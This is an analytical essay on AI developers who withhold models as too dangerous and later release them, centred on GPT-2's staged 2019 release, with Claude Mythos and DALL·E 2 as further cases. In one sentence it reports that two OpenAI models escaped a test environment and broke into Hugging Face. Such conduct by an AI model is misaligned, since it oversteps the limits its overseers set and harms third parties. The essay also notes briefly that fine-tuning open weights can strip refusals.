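# What It Shows When AI Developers Release What They Had Withheld as Too Dangerous

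## What a reversal can and cannot show about an earlier warning

AI developers sometimes announce a new system but decline to release it, saying that other people could use it to do serious harm. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model (a program that writes text by predicting the next word), and published the full version nine months later. In 2026 Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees, kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* treats the two decisions as the same move. Several other companies also withheld systems for this reason in the years between.

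A *hazard claim* is a developer's public statement that releasing a model or a piece of information would enable serious harm. *Withholding* means keeping that model or information from the public while admitting that it exists. A *reversal* is the later release of all or part of what was withheld.

If a model was too dangerous to release in February, why was it fit for release in November? One answer is that the danger was a pretext, and the company really wanted headlines or a head start. Many machine-learning researchers said this about GPT-2 in 2019, while people who worked on AI policy mostly approved of OpenAI's caution, according to a retrospective from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar charge against Anthropic, accusing it of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos, according to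 Index.vn's *Sam Altman criticizes Anthropic's Claude Mythos marketing as fear-based*. Altman sells a competing product, so readers have reason to be careful with his account of Anthropic's motives, but he could still be right.

### What a developer can hold back

A trained model consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers (often many billions of them) that training has adjusted. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and pass on copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls releasing the weights one-directional, because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse the decision. It can ask the sites that host the files to stop further downloads, but existing copies will remain in circulation. Users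 can also train an open model a little further on their own examples, which is often enough to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

The usual alternative is an *API*, paid access to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer can monitor use and cut off people who abuse the model. It can also add a *safeguard classifier*, a separate AI system that detects dangerous requests and stops the model from answering them. These controls can fail, but the developer can tighten them when they do. *Staged release* means publishing a model in steps, by size or by group of users, with time between steps to look for harm.

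The word "release" covers acts with very different consequences. A company that called its weights too dangerous to publish does not contradict itself by later selling access through an API, but it owes a better explanation if it publishes the weights, because it cannot undo that.

Besides models, developers withhold information such as training methods, details of a flaw, and sometimes test results. The standard vocabulary for this comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper describes several ways this can happen. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can be dangerous even without details, because a capable reader can work them out, and merely demonstrating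 that something is possible encourages others to try it. Drawing attention to well-known facts can also make them more dangerous, because it helps an attacker see which of many options are worth pursuing.

Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release can do harm even if the warning is true. Withholding the weights keeps the data secret, but the announcement still spreads the idea. Rivals learn that such a model can be built, and attackers learn where to look. Bostrom adds that clumsy concealment can backfire because people infer that a secret must be valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

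### Sincerity, correctness and the choice to withhold

People arguing about these episodes tend to conflate whether the developer believed its warning, whether the warning was correct, and whether withholding the model was the right response. These questions can have any combination of answers. For example, a company can sincerely fear a model that turns out to be harmless, or overstate its fears for publicity and happen to be right.

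A reversal bears mainly on sincerity. If the people who issued the warning later act as though it had never applied, that is some reason to doubt that they believed it. But belief isn't a single switch. Bostrom notes that a person may give alms both to relieve the poor and to look generous, and a company may likewise fear misuse and enjoy the attention that the fear brings. His typology even has a place for the commercial motive, since it counts as a hazard the risk that one firm obtains another's intellectual property. A developer that calls its technical details hazardous may be describing, accurately, a hazard to itself. (The harm in a hazard claim, as defined above, is harm to other people.)

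One way to sort out a company's mixed motives is to ask whether it would still have withheld the model if it had thought the model harmless. If so, the danger was a pretext. If not, the danger affected the decision, whatever else the company gained. Outsiders can rarely test this directly, though documents and testimony from former staff sometimes help.

A company can contain researchers who mean a warning literally and executives who find it useful, so a later release may show only which group prevailed. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported alarm inside both companies, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Some of the employees feared that their leadership would put profits ahead of safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

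The main evidence on whether the warning was correct is whether harm follows release, but an absence of harm is weaker evidence against the warning than it seems. Suppose a developer warns that release carries a one-in-ten chance of a serious attack. If the warning is correct, about nine in ten such releases will still lead to no serious attack, so a year without one is likely whether or not the warning was correct. The released model may also differ from the one that was withheld. If the developer has added a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, the classifier may be the reason no attacks occurred.

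Open weights ought to give a cleaner test than an API, because users can remove the safeguards. However, Tse and colleagues point out that once weights are public, the developer can no longer observe how people use the model or trace a given misuse back to it. An API gives the developer records of use, but only for a model with its safeguards in place. A lack of reported harm is therefore modest evidence in both cases, and it becomes stronger only when somebody has looked hard for harm and would probably have found it.

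The choice to withhold should be judged on what the developer knew at the time, since precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never arrives. A correct warning can still lead to a poor decision, for instance when defenders of computer systems need the model more than attackers do, or when competitors are so close behind that delay achieves almost nothing. Keeping a model from customers is also only a partial remedy if the worry is what the model may do by itself. An Anthropic spokesperson, in the reply to Axios quoted by IBTimes UK, said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI had by then acknowledged that two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

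### Why a sincere developer may follow its rivals

The most common explanation for a reversal is that others had released something similar. To critics this sounds like an admission that the warning was about competition all along, but whether they are right depends on *marginal risk*, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts this idea at the centre of the debate over open weights. In its simplest example, a language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. The same information is on the internet, so the danger that the model adds is different from the danger of the information itself.

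Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating the added risk. An analyst identifies the threat, including the attackers and their resources; establishes how much of that harm already occurs; lists existing defences; looks for evidence that the model makes things worse; considers how easily defences could adapt; and states the remaining uncertainties. They graded seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Someone could therefore raise an alarm in good faith, citing published research, and still lack the comparison that would show whether a release mattered. The gaps in the studies do not prove that the dangers were imaginary.

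The paper works through two cases and reaches opposite conclusions. It rates the marginal risk of open models as low for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers had long had other tools for the job and it reports no known evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. It rates the risk as considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models let non-experts produce pictures of a particular person on ordinary hardware, and there were already documented victims. An assessment of marginal risk applies to particular models at a particular date, and the one for software flaws, made in February 2024, is now dated. By Anthropic's account, which The Decoder reports, Mythos Preview found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

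The harm that a release would add can fall as well as rise, which matters for reversals. In an invented example, a model that is alone on the market would enable 100 additional frauds a year. Then a rival offers an equally capable model to the same public, and most of the would-be fraudsters use that. The first developer still thinks that such a model enables about 100 frauds a year, but it now estimates that withholding its own would prevent only five.

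The reasoning depends on conditions that a developer can cheat on. The rival's model must match the developer's in access as well as ability. If the rival offers a monitored API and the developer responds with downloadable weights, the developer has given attackers something they did not have. The rival should also have already released its model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count the systems they *expect* from competitors, each could behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. Even an honest comparison has a weakness. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how total risk can climb unnoticed if the baseline moves with every release.

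A sincere developer may have a further reason to keep up with competitors, even if the marginal risk is not small. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous development in 2026, it argued in its policy document that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage, along with chief science officer Jared Kaplan's remark that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". A developer could sincerely believe this argument and be right, but one with no worries about safety could make the same argument, so the statement by itself does little to show which kind of developer is making it.

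### How far a release should move an outsider's opinion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, makes this more exact. It uses a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an observation is if one explanation is true than if another is. A ratio near 1 means that the observation does little to distinguish the two explanations. The figures in the example below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

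Suppose 200 developers have each withheld a model as too dangerous, half of them sincerely and half using the danger as a pretext. An outsider who knows nothing else should put the chance that any one of them was sincere at 50%. A rival then releases an equivalent model. Suppose a sincere developer follows with probability 0.8, because the marginal risk has dropped, and a pretextual one with probability 0.95. Then 80 sincere developers and 95 pretextual ones release their models, so 46% of those that released were sincere. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84, so an outsider who sees a developer release its model learns very little about whether the developer was sincere.

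A release counts heavily against the developer's sincerity if no rival has released anything, nobody has built a safeguard, and no new test has lowered the estimate of danger. Suppose a sincere developer would still release in that situation with probability 0.05, through pressure or carelessness, while a pretextual one, which releases whenever its product is ready, would do so with probability 0.4. Among 100 developers of each kind, 5 sincere and 40 pretextual ones would release, so a release lowers the probability that the developer was sincere from 50% to 11%.

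Under the first pair of figures, 20 sincere developers and only 5 pretextual ones are still holding back after a rival's release, so the probability that a holdout is sincere should rise to 80%. On these assumptions, continuing to withhold after a rival's release is far more informative about a developer's sincerity than following with a release.

| Belief in sincerity at the start | After a release that follows a rival's | After a release with nothing relevant changed | After continued withholding despite a rival's release |
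|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 3% | 50% |
| 50% | 46% | 11% | 80% |
| 80% | 77% | 33% | 94% |

This result depends heavily on the 0.8. Someone who thinks a truly frightened company would hold out no matter what its competitors did might put that figure at 0.3, and the same release would then cut belief in the company's sincerity from 50% to 24%. Much of the disagreement over reversals is probably about how a sincere developer behaves under competition. People may agree about the facts of a release and still differ on this, depending on how much weight they give to marginal risk.

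The two-way split oversimplifies by treating the developer as the same agent throughout. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses a similar difficulty in relations between states, which it calls the *type shift* problem. The usual models of signalling assume that a sender's motives stay fixed, but in reality the people in charge change, and so do the aims of those who remain. The same is true of companies, so a release two years after a warning may show that the developer no longer cares about the danger without showing whether it cared at the time.

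### What to ask of each case

Since the same act can mean so little or so much, the evidence has to come from its circumstances. Five questions get at them.

1. *Did the developer state a release condition?* A release condition is what the developer said, when it withheld, would have to be true before release. Without one, almost any later event can serve as the explanation. Anthropic gave a fairly specific condition for models of the Mythos class: it would first try out the necessary safeguards on a less dangerous model. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made a related point when OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026. In her view, which Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports, slowing down means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, and no fixed delay can stand in for that. A condition of this sort lets outsiders check whether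 the developer met it, provided that it says what the bar is.

2. *What changed before the release?* Engineers may have patched the flaw that the model could exploit, or the developer may have built a safeguard, or an equivalent may have become available elsewhere. Each of these lowers the danger of a release in a different way, and each leaves traces that someone outside the company can look for. Finding none moves a case towards the 11% column, with the caution that some real changes happen out of sight.

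3. *Does the timing follow the hazard or the market?* A release that comes soon after a successful test of safeguards fits a worry about harm. One that coincides with the launch of the developer's own product, when nothing outside has altered, fits a commercial plan. A rival's launch is the ambiguous case, because it alters the hazard and the market on the same day.

4. *What stayed restricted?* A developer may open an API and keep the weights, or offer the model to everyone while blocking the most dangerous kind of request. If the remaining restriction matches the original warning and annoys paying customers, it suggests that somebody still believes the warning.

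5. *What did withholding cost the developer?* An expression of concern costs nothing to make, so a developer with no concern can make it just as easily.

Scholars of international relations have studied costly signals for decades, because governments need to know whether a rival means what it says. CSET applied their work to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which Toner co-wrote. A *costly signal* is a statement or action that will lose the sender money, reputation or political standing if it backs down. CSET distinguishes four mechanisms. *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. *Sunk costs* are incurred at the start, *installment costs* are incurred over time, and *reducible costs* are incurred at the start but can be recovered depending on what the sender does later. The scheme comes from the political scientist Kai Quek, who tested it in experiments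 in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). He found that every mechanism could improve credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low.

Withholding a model can involve all four kinds of costly signal. Publishing a release condition ties the developer's hands. Money spent on testing is a sunk cost, while a safeguard classifier looks more like a reducible cost, since it may later allow the company to sell the model. The revenue lost each month that a finished product stays unreleased is an installment cost, and CSET's report used Anthropic's delay of its first chatbot, Claude, as an example. The penalty for breaking a published commitment should take effect when the developer reverses its decision. If customers and journalists let a broken commitment pass, there was never much of a penalty, and the next such promise deserves less credit.

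Costs are hard to judge from outside. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may think about them differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional. Self-reported costs need particular care. Anthropic told Axios that it might hold models back "even when it costs us". According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, it also said that it had delayed pretraining (the first, large-scale phase of training) for a recent model to strengthen security. The delay is better evidence than the promise, though its value depends on how long it lasted and what else was holding up the work.

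The relevant figure is the net cost of waiting, which is what the developer could have earned by releasing on the day it chose to wait, minus the value of the publicity and any income from selected customers in the meantime. Patell and Guest observe that an aggressive state can feign restraint and bide its time if the eventual gain is large enough. A company can do the same with even less to lose. If its product needs another three months of engineering, it can say it is withholding the product for safety during those months and lose nothing.

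## GPT-2: a language model withheld for nine months in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on the text of 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for a page in a matching style, but it often failed. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) reports that a good sample took a few tries, that about half the attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

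### What OpenAI claimed in February

OpenAI said people might misuse such a system to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick readers into handing over money or passwords). It therefore withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It published a technical paper, a model about a twelfth of the full size, and the code for generating text with it.

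OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish the result, but hoped that fewer organisations would be able to do so at first, leaving time for a discussion. Its only commitment about the future was to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. OpenAI could keep that promise without ever publishing the model, so it was not a release condition.

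The phrase "too dangerous to release" comes from the press, and OpenAI's post contains nothing so definite. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* describes how the stronger claim spread. OpenAI had emailed selected journalists under an embargo, so their stories appeared together on Valentine's Day. Half of the email was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing such models in general, and the headlines combined the two. OpenAI later explained that it had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but could not be sure it was safe. Its representatives added that they were more worried about text generators in general than about GPT-2.

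The correction did not spread widely. In November, Sophos' *AI wordsmith too dangerous to be released has been released* (2019) and IFLScience's *The creators of this fake news generator* still attributed the judgement to the model's creators. OpenAI is partly to blame. It had let a few journalists try the full model, but Matt Gardner, a language-processing researcher quoted by The Next Web, knew of no researcher who had seen it.

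The difference in wording affects how the later release looks. A company that declares a model too dangerous and publishes it nine months later has to explain why its judgment changed. OpenAI had said something closer to "we can't yet tell, and we'd like some time", so it could release the model later without contradicting itself. But this was still a claim about hazard, since the post gave concern about malicious uses as the reason for withholding the model, and OpenAI owed the public some account of what it had learned by the time it changed course.

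### Four releases and a plan that was not the original one

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019. Its early posts list the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, but OpenAI later revised these counts to the ones below.

| Month | Parameters | Main reasons given for publishing this size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Much smaller than the full model, and enough for researchers to experiment with |
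| May | 355 million | Less open to misuse than the full model, and many others could already train an equivalent |
| August | 774 million | No malicious use found so far, and several beneficial uses |
| November | 1.5 billion | Helps people to detect GPT-2's output, completes a test of staged release, and is only slightly more convincing than the August model |

OpenAI based its May decision partly on marginal risk, though it didn't use the term. It judged that the 355M model carried more risk than the small one and substantially less than the full one, and that many groups could already build something similar. It also considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each size, how much human help that took, how soon others would publish their own versions, and how strongly people wanted the model for good purposes. OpenAI said it was still uncertain about some of these factors.

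In August 2019, OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 more than twice the size of the last one, even though it wrote in the same post that studies of how convincing readers found synthetic text had made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". The reassuring evidence came from how people used the models. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI had looked for malicious use and found none, but it had found people using the smaller models to complete computer code, correct grammar and build question-answering systems for medicine.

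OpenAI also came closest to setting a release condition in August. It planned to publish the full model "in a few months" unless a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774M version, changed its mind. This was better than February's promise because it named things that could stop the release. But OpenAI didn't say how bad a finding would have to be, and when one of its partners reported something alarming, it went ahead with the release.

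When OpenAI announced the full model in November, it wrote that it had "continued with our original staged release plan" although others had released larger models since August. The record from February does not support the word "original". OpenAI's first post doesn't mention stages or a larger version to come, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained in February that OpenAI was withholding its research with no date or plan for a final release. OpenAI introduced staged release in its May update, as CSET also records, and MIT Technology Review described that update as a revision of OpenAI's stance.

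OpenAI may have planned a staged release from the start. It did publish a small model first, and a company that calls its decision an experiment is entitled to revise it. But its stated purpose changed from making abuse harder and gaining time in February to giving other developers "a test case of a full staged release process" by November. Such a test case has to end in a release, whatever has happened to the hazard, so this reason would have applied just as well if GPT-2 had turned out rather worse than expected. I think the change is better evidence that OpenAI tidied up its account afterward than that its warning was false, but we can't assume that its November explanation was also its reason in February.

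### What the tests found

Between May and November, OpenAI's partners gathered most of the available evidence about GPT-2's dangers. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news stories and asked whether they were credible. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI explained in a footnote that a person had generated samples with the model and selected some of them, to imitate how a disinformation team would operate. The result therefore applies to GPT-2 with a human editor, and is weaker evidence about the fully automated mass production of text that the February post had raised as a possibility.

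In a later Cornell survey, people rated the 355M model's credibility at 6.07 out of 10, the 774M model's at 6.72 and the full model's at 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small last increase, 0.19 points, made it more inclined to publish the full model. But OpenAI had released the 774M model itself about ten weeks earlier. Measured from the 355M model, released in May, the increase was 0.84 points, more than four times as large. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of this kind of moving baseline, and in this case OpenAI moved it through its own release rather than a rival's. Staged release is especially prone to this problem because each step, if small enough, will look harmless when judged only against the one before.

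Credibility is also an incomplete measure of harm. A spammer cares about how many usable messages a model produces per hour and how much editing they need, and a model could improve much on both while its best articles were rated about as credible as before.

OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but judged that this was not good enough to use alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. To see why 95% is too low, suppose that a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a model, and that the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six accusations would be false. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and 990 human ones.

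OpenAI nevertheless gave detection as a reason for publishing the weights. The argument is weaker than it appears, because in May the company had already released about 250,000 samples from each size of model, including the full one, and researchers could train a detector on those. But they could not produce new kinds of sample without the weights. OpenAI had found that detection accuracy depended heavily on the method used to draw text from the model, and in August it had reported that fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of texts) lowered accuracy further. Anyone building a detector to catch a determined opponent needed to test it against both. The release therefore helped defenders, but it also let opponents run the same tests, and OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its detector would help people evade it.

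In the most worrying study, researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing and got synthetic propaganda for each ideology. A finding like this from a partner might have changed the release plan. It showed that extremists could adapt the model, but not that any had done so or that they were short of propaganda.

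OpenAI monitored online forums for misuse and found people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had used it that way. However, skilled groups do not usually plan their operations on public forums, and OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of all threats and that motivated actors could build their own models. The public also had only the smaller versions until November, so an absence of misuse was evidence only about those.

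On the whole, OpenAI had more evidence against release in November than in February. Readers believed the text, extremists could customise the model, and detectors were not reliable enough. If the danger of *this release* had nonetheless fallen, it was because of what people outside OpenAI could now build.

### The copies

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019), a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, estimated the cost of copying GPT-2 in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. He started from the previous model, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 was ten times larger, so training a copy in a month would take about 80 processors, which would cost around $50,000 to rent. He doubled that figure to allow for mistakes. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and train a copy for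 about $20,000. He expected the first successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to replicate GPT-2. Google lent him the computing power through a research programme, and he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. He announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. People gave him reasons, and after talking to OpenAI and other researchers he decided to keep the model private.

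By then he also knew that his copy was poor. Leahy's *Addendum* compares his model with OpenAI's by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, OpenAI's model scored 8.63 and his scored 109.47. He thought his model was probably no more dangerous than the smallest one OpenAI had published. He withheld it anyway, partly because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better one and partly because publishing it would undermine his message about cooperation.

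The Leahy story is weak evidence that anyone could copy GPT-2 or that researchers could restrain themselves, though people have told it as proof of both. He had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and code that followed the paper closely, but his model still fell far short, which suggests that withholding the training details had some effect. His restraint shows little because nobody would have much wanted the model he held back.

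The most important copy of GPT-2 came from Brown University in late August. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how two master's students with no experience of language modelling trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers were also withholding its largest versions. The students' model had about the same perplexity as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. They published the weights, arguing that many others could also replicate GPT-2 and that such models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

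So withholding GPT-2 delayed public access to a comparable model by about six months. OpenAI then withheld its own version for roughly ten more weeks. The previous section treated continued withholding after an equivalent appears as a sign of sincerity, but it should count for little here, since OpenAI had no product waiting and lost no sales.

Developers also replicated GPT-2 with larger models that they kept private. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and its August timeline lists a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters trained by the chip company NVIDIA. These replications show that the knowledge was spreading, but they did not change what an ordinary spammer could download, and they are a much weaker justification for open weights than the Brown model.

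OpenAI's example had some influence on other developers. Hugging Face and the Grover team adopted staged releases, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345M version of its text generator, matching what was already public. The delay would presumably have been shorter if all of them had published everything at once, though it still ended sooner than it would have if the Brown students had agreed with them. Any voluntary norm among dozens of groups is weak when a single defection is enough to end it.

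### The argument over withholding

Howard summarised academic researchers' reaction as largely negative. They complained that GPT-2 was nothing special, mainly a bigger version of an existing model, and that OpenAI could only have withheld it to generate hype. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human can also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies.

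The complaint that GPT-2's method was not novel is correct, but it doesn't address the hazard, because a spammer can use a model whether or not its algorithm is original. Howard replied that in the history of technology the hard part is usually showing that something can be done, and that his own warnings about language models had made little impression until people could see OpenAI's model working. His reply is awkward for OpenAI, because if the demonstration is the most important step, OpenAI took it in February when it published the samples and the paper, and held back the part that anyone with $100,000 could supply.

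Howard could not decide whether OpenAI should release the model. A delay would give people time to prepare, as when computer-security researchers report a flaw privately before publishing it. But he thought the most likely abuser was a foreign government, which could afford to make its own copy, while small organisations that might have built defences could not. Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, objected more strongly, telling MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

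EFF disputed the analogy with software security. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of keeping a software flaw secret until its maker has fixed it. With fake text, there is no maker to notify and no patch to wait for. EFF argued that secrecy would not reduce the risk, however long it lasted, and that the risk would grow as powerful institutions built their own versions. It also criticised OpenAI for publishing a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment, and for denying outsiders the access they needed to carry one out.

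The later record supports EFF's view that the hazard had no patch. After nine months of work, the best detector was still inadequate by OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI moved toward EFF's position on access. From May it shared the larger models with partners, who produced the measurements that had been missing in February. But EFF's claim that secrecy could achieve nothing goes too far, because people can prepare for a hazard that has no patch. Six months of public awareness and new research on detection had some value, though nobody can say how much.

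Two essays in the online magazine The Gradient disagreed about this. Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* distinguished destructive technologies, such as weapons, from deceptive ones. Zhang argued that knowing about Photoshop makes people harder to fool with a doctored photograph, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout. Stalin could erase his enemies from pictures because few people realised that it was possible. Zhang concluded that the best defence against deceptive technologies is to make their power widely known, which open release does. If OpenAI believed that a short delay was necessary, he wrote, it should commit to a release date.

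In his reply in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, Eric Zelikman was mainly concerned about astroturfing, which means faking popular support for a cause. A machine could write thousands of short, varied comments in favour of anything, and readers who knew this still couldn't tell which comments were real. Knowing about fakes protects people from being fooled by one picture, but in a forum full of convincing bots it would probably make them stop believing anyone. Zelikman considered possible adaptations, such as ending anonymity or trusting only a small circle, and found that the internet would lose something valuable with each.

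This seems the better argument on the narrow point. Zhang's Photoshop case works because photographs are mostly used to support a claim made in words, but with GPT-2 the words themselves were in doubt. That doesn't mean withholding was right. Zelikman conceded that a copy would probably be online within months, and that large corporations and governments, who had the most to gain from abusing the model, could easily pay for their own. He hoped the delay would lead to legislation and debate, and thought a flat refusal to publish would focus people's attention better than an announced postponement.

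That defence comes close to conceding the critics' charge. If OpenAI withheld the model to make people talk about the dangers of AI research, it meant to attract publicity. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that where none existed "you have to generate [your own] evidence". A developer who wants to create such an example needs people to believe its model is dangerous, so it has a reason to present the model that way.

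Some observers thought withholding GPT-2 set a useful precedent, even though this model hardly needed such caution. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought staged release did little in this case because GPT-2 was too easy to copy, but expected later projects to benefit from having the option. CSET reported that the policy specialists who approved of OpenAI's caution did so "even if this particular work was not especially risky". Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, applauded OpenAI's intentions but questioned whether all the fanfare was warranted.

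### Who gained

OpenAI earned no money directly from the November release. Anyone could download the weights for free, and the company had no product that depended on them. Other businesses benefited first. Deep TabNine, for example, was a code-completion tool that its developers had built on one of the smaller models by July. This makes it less likely that OpenAI had used the danger as cover for a commercial head start, because it gave any such lead away before profiting from it.

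The publicity theory is harder to dismiss, because the publicity would have come in February. Once it had the headlines, a company interested only in attention would lose nothing by publishing the model later, and might get a second round of coverage. A sincere developer and an attention-seeking one would both release the model for free, so the release doesn't show which OpenAI was. Publicity was also useful to OpenAI for recruiting and business. Its February and November posts both end by inviting readers to apply for jobs, and it acquired a profit-making arm over the same year. The Next Web called it a non-profit in its story on the February announcement, and by August MIT Technology Review was calling it a for-profit.

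Between withholding GPT-2 and releasing it in full, OpenAI negotiated agreements with four research institutions, published findings that made its own model look worse, and talked at length to a student who was threatening to defy it. This work was tedious, though not expensive, and a company that wanted only publicity could have skipped it. OpenAI's staff most likely meant the warning in its hedged February form and were pleased by the attention. The commercial pattern that critics suspected fits GPT-3 better, because in 2020 OpenAI kept that model's weights and sold access through an API.

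### The model and the hazard

The full GPT-2 model has been freely available since November 2019, and no known disaster followed. That is decent evidence that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous. It is also often taken to show that the warning was silly, but OpenAI's stated concern was with "large language models". In November, OpenAI also predicted that misuse would become more likely as the generated text became more reliable and coherent. Better models have since arrived, and researchers have measured each of the main abuses on the February list.

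Spam changed most visibly. In 2025 researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago, working with the security company Barracuda, ran AI-text detectors over unwanted email from February 2022 to April 2025. They estimated that by the end of the period AI wrote 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise, a fraud in which the sender poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. These are shares, not volumes, so they don't show that people received more spam than they otherwise would have. They also don't show whether anyone used GPT-2 in the early years, because the researchers calibrated their detectors by assuming that humans had written everything before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

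AI helps phishing criminals mainly by saving labour. In a 2024 study of 101 participants by Fred Heiding and colleagues, 12% of recipients clicked on a link in ordinary phishing emails, compared with 54% for emails that an AI system had researched and written for each person. Emails by human experts also achieved 54%. A fraudster could already have hired an expert, but not enough experts to write to everyone on a long list. OpenAI had worried about exactly this kind of scale in its February post.

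In 2025, Morgan Wack and colleagues reported that a propaganda website with ties to Russia had started using a language model to produce its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the old ones. The study shows that a real propaganda outlet found the technology useful, but not that the outlet changed anyone's vote.

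OpenAI was therefore broadly right about the kinds of abuse, but the harms depended on GPT-2's successors. Withholding GPT-2 for nine months could do almost nothing about them, except through what people learned from the debate in the meantime. The more extreme fears of 2019 have held up less well. Howard had told a reporter that machines could fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that would be "impossible to filter". Barracuda's filters caught the messages in its sample, which is somewhat reassuring, but such a sample can't include messages the filters missed.

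## DALL·E 2 and Imagen: image generators restricted in 2022

In April 2022 OpenAI presented DALL·E 2, a model that turns a written description into a picture, sometimes one that could pass for a photograph. OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website. That allowed it to loosen its rules gradually, and by the end of September anyone could sign up and edit photographs of real people. Google announced a similar model, Imagen, in May, but published only a paper and sample pictures. In August a start-up called Stability AI released a comparable generator as a free download. OpenAI credited better safeguards for its September changes, but the new competition could also explain them.

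### OpenAI's rules for DALL·E 2

In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL·E 2, and one of their main suggestions was to release it only to trusted users at first. OpenAI took the advice, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). It first gave access to about 400 staff, board members, and hand-picked academics and artists, and barred them all from using the model commercially. On 18 May it announced that it would admit up to 1,000 people a week from a waitlist.

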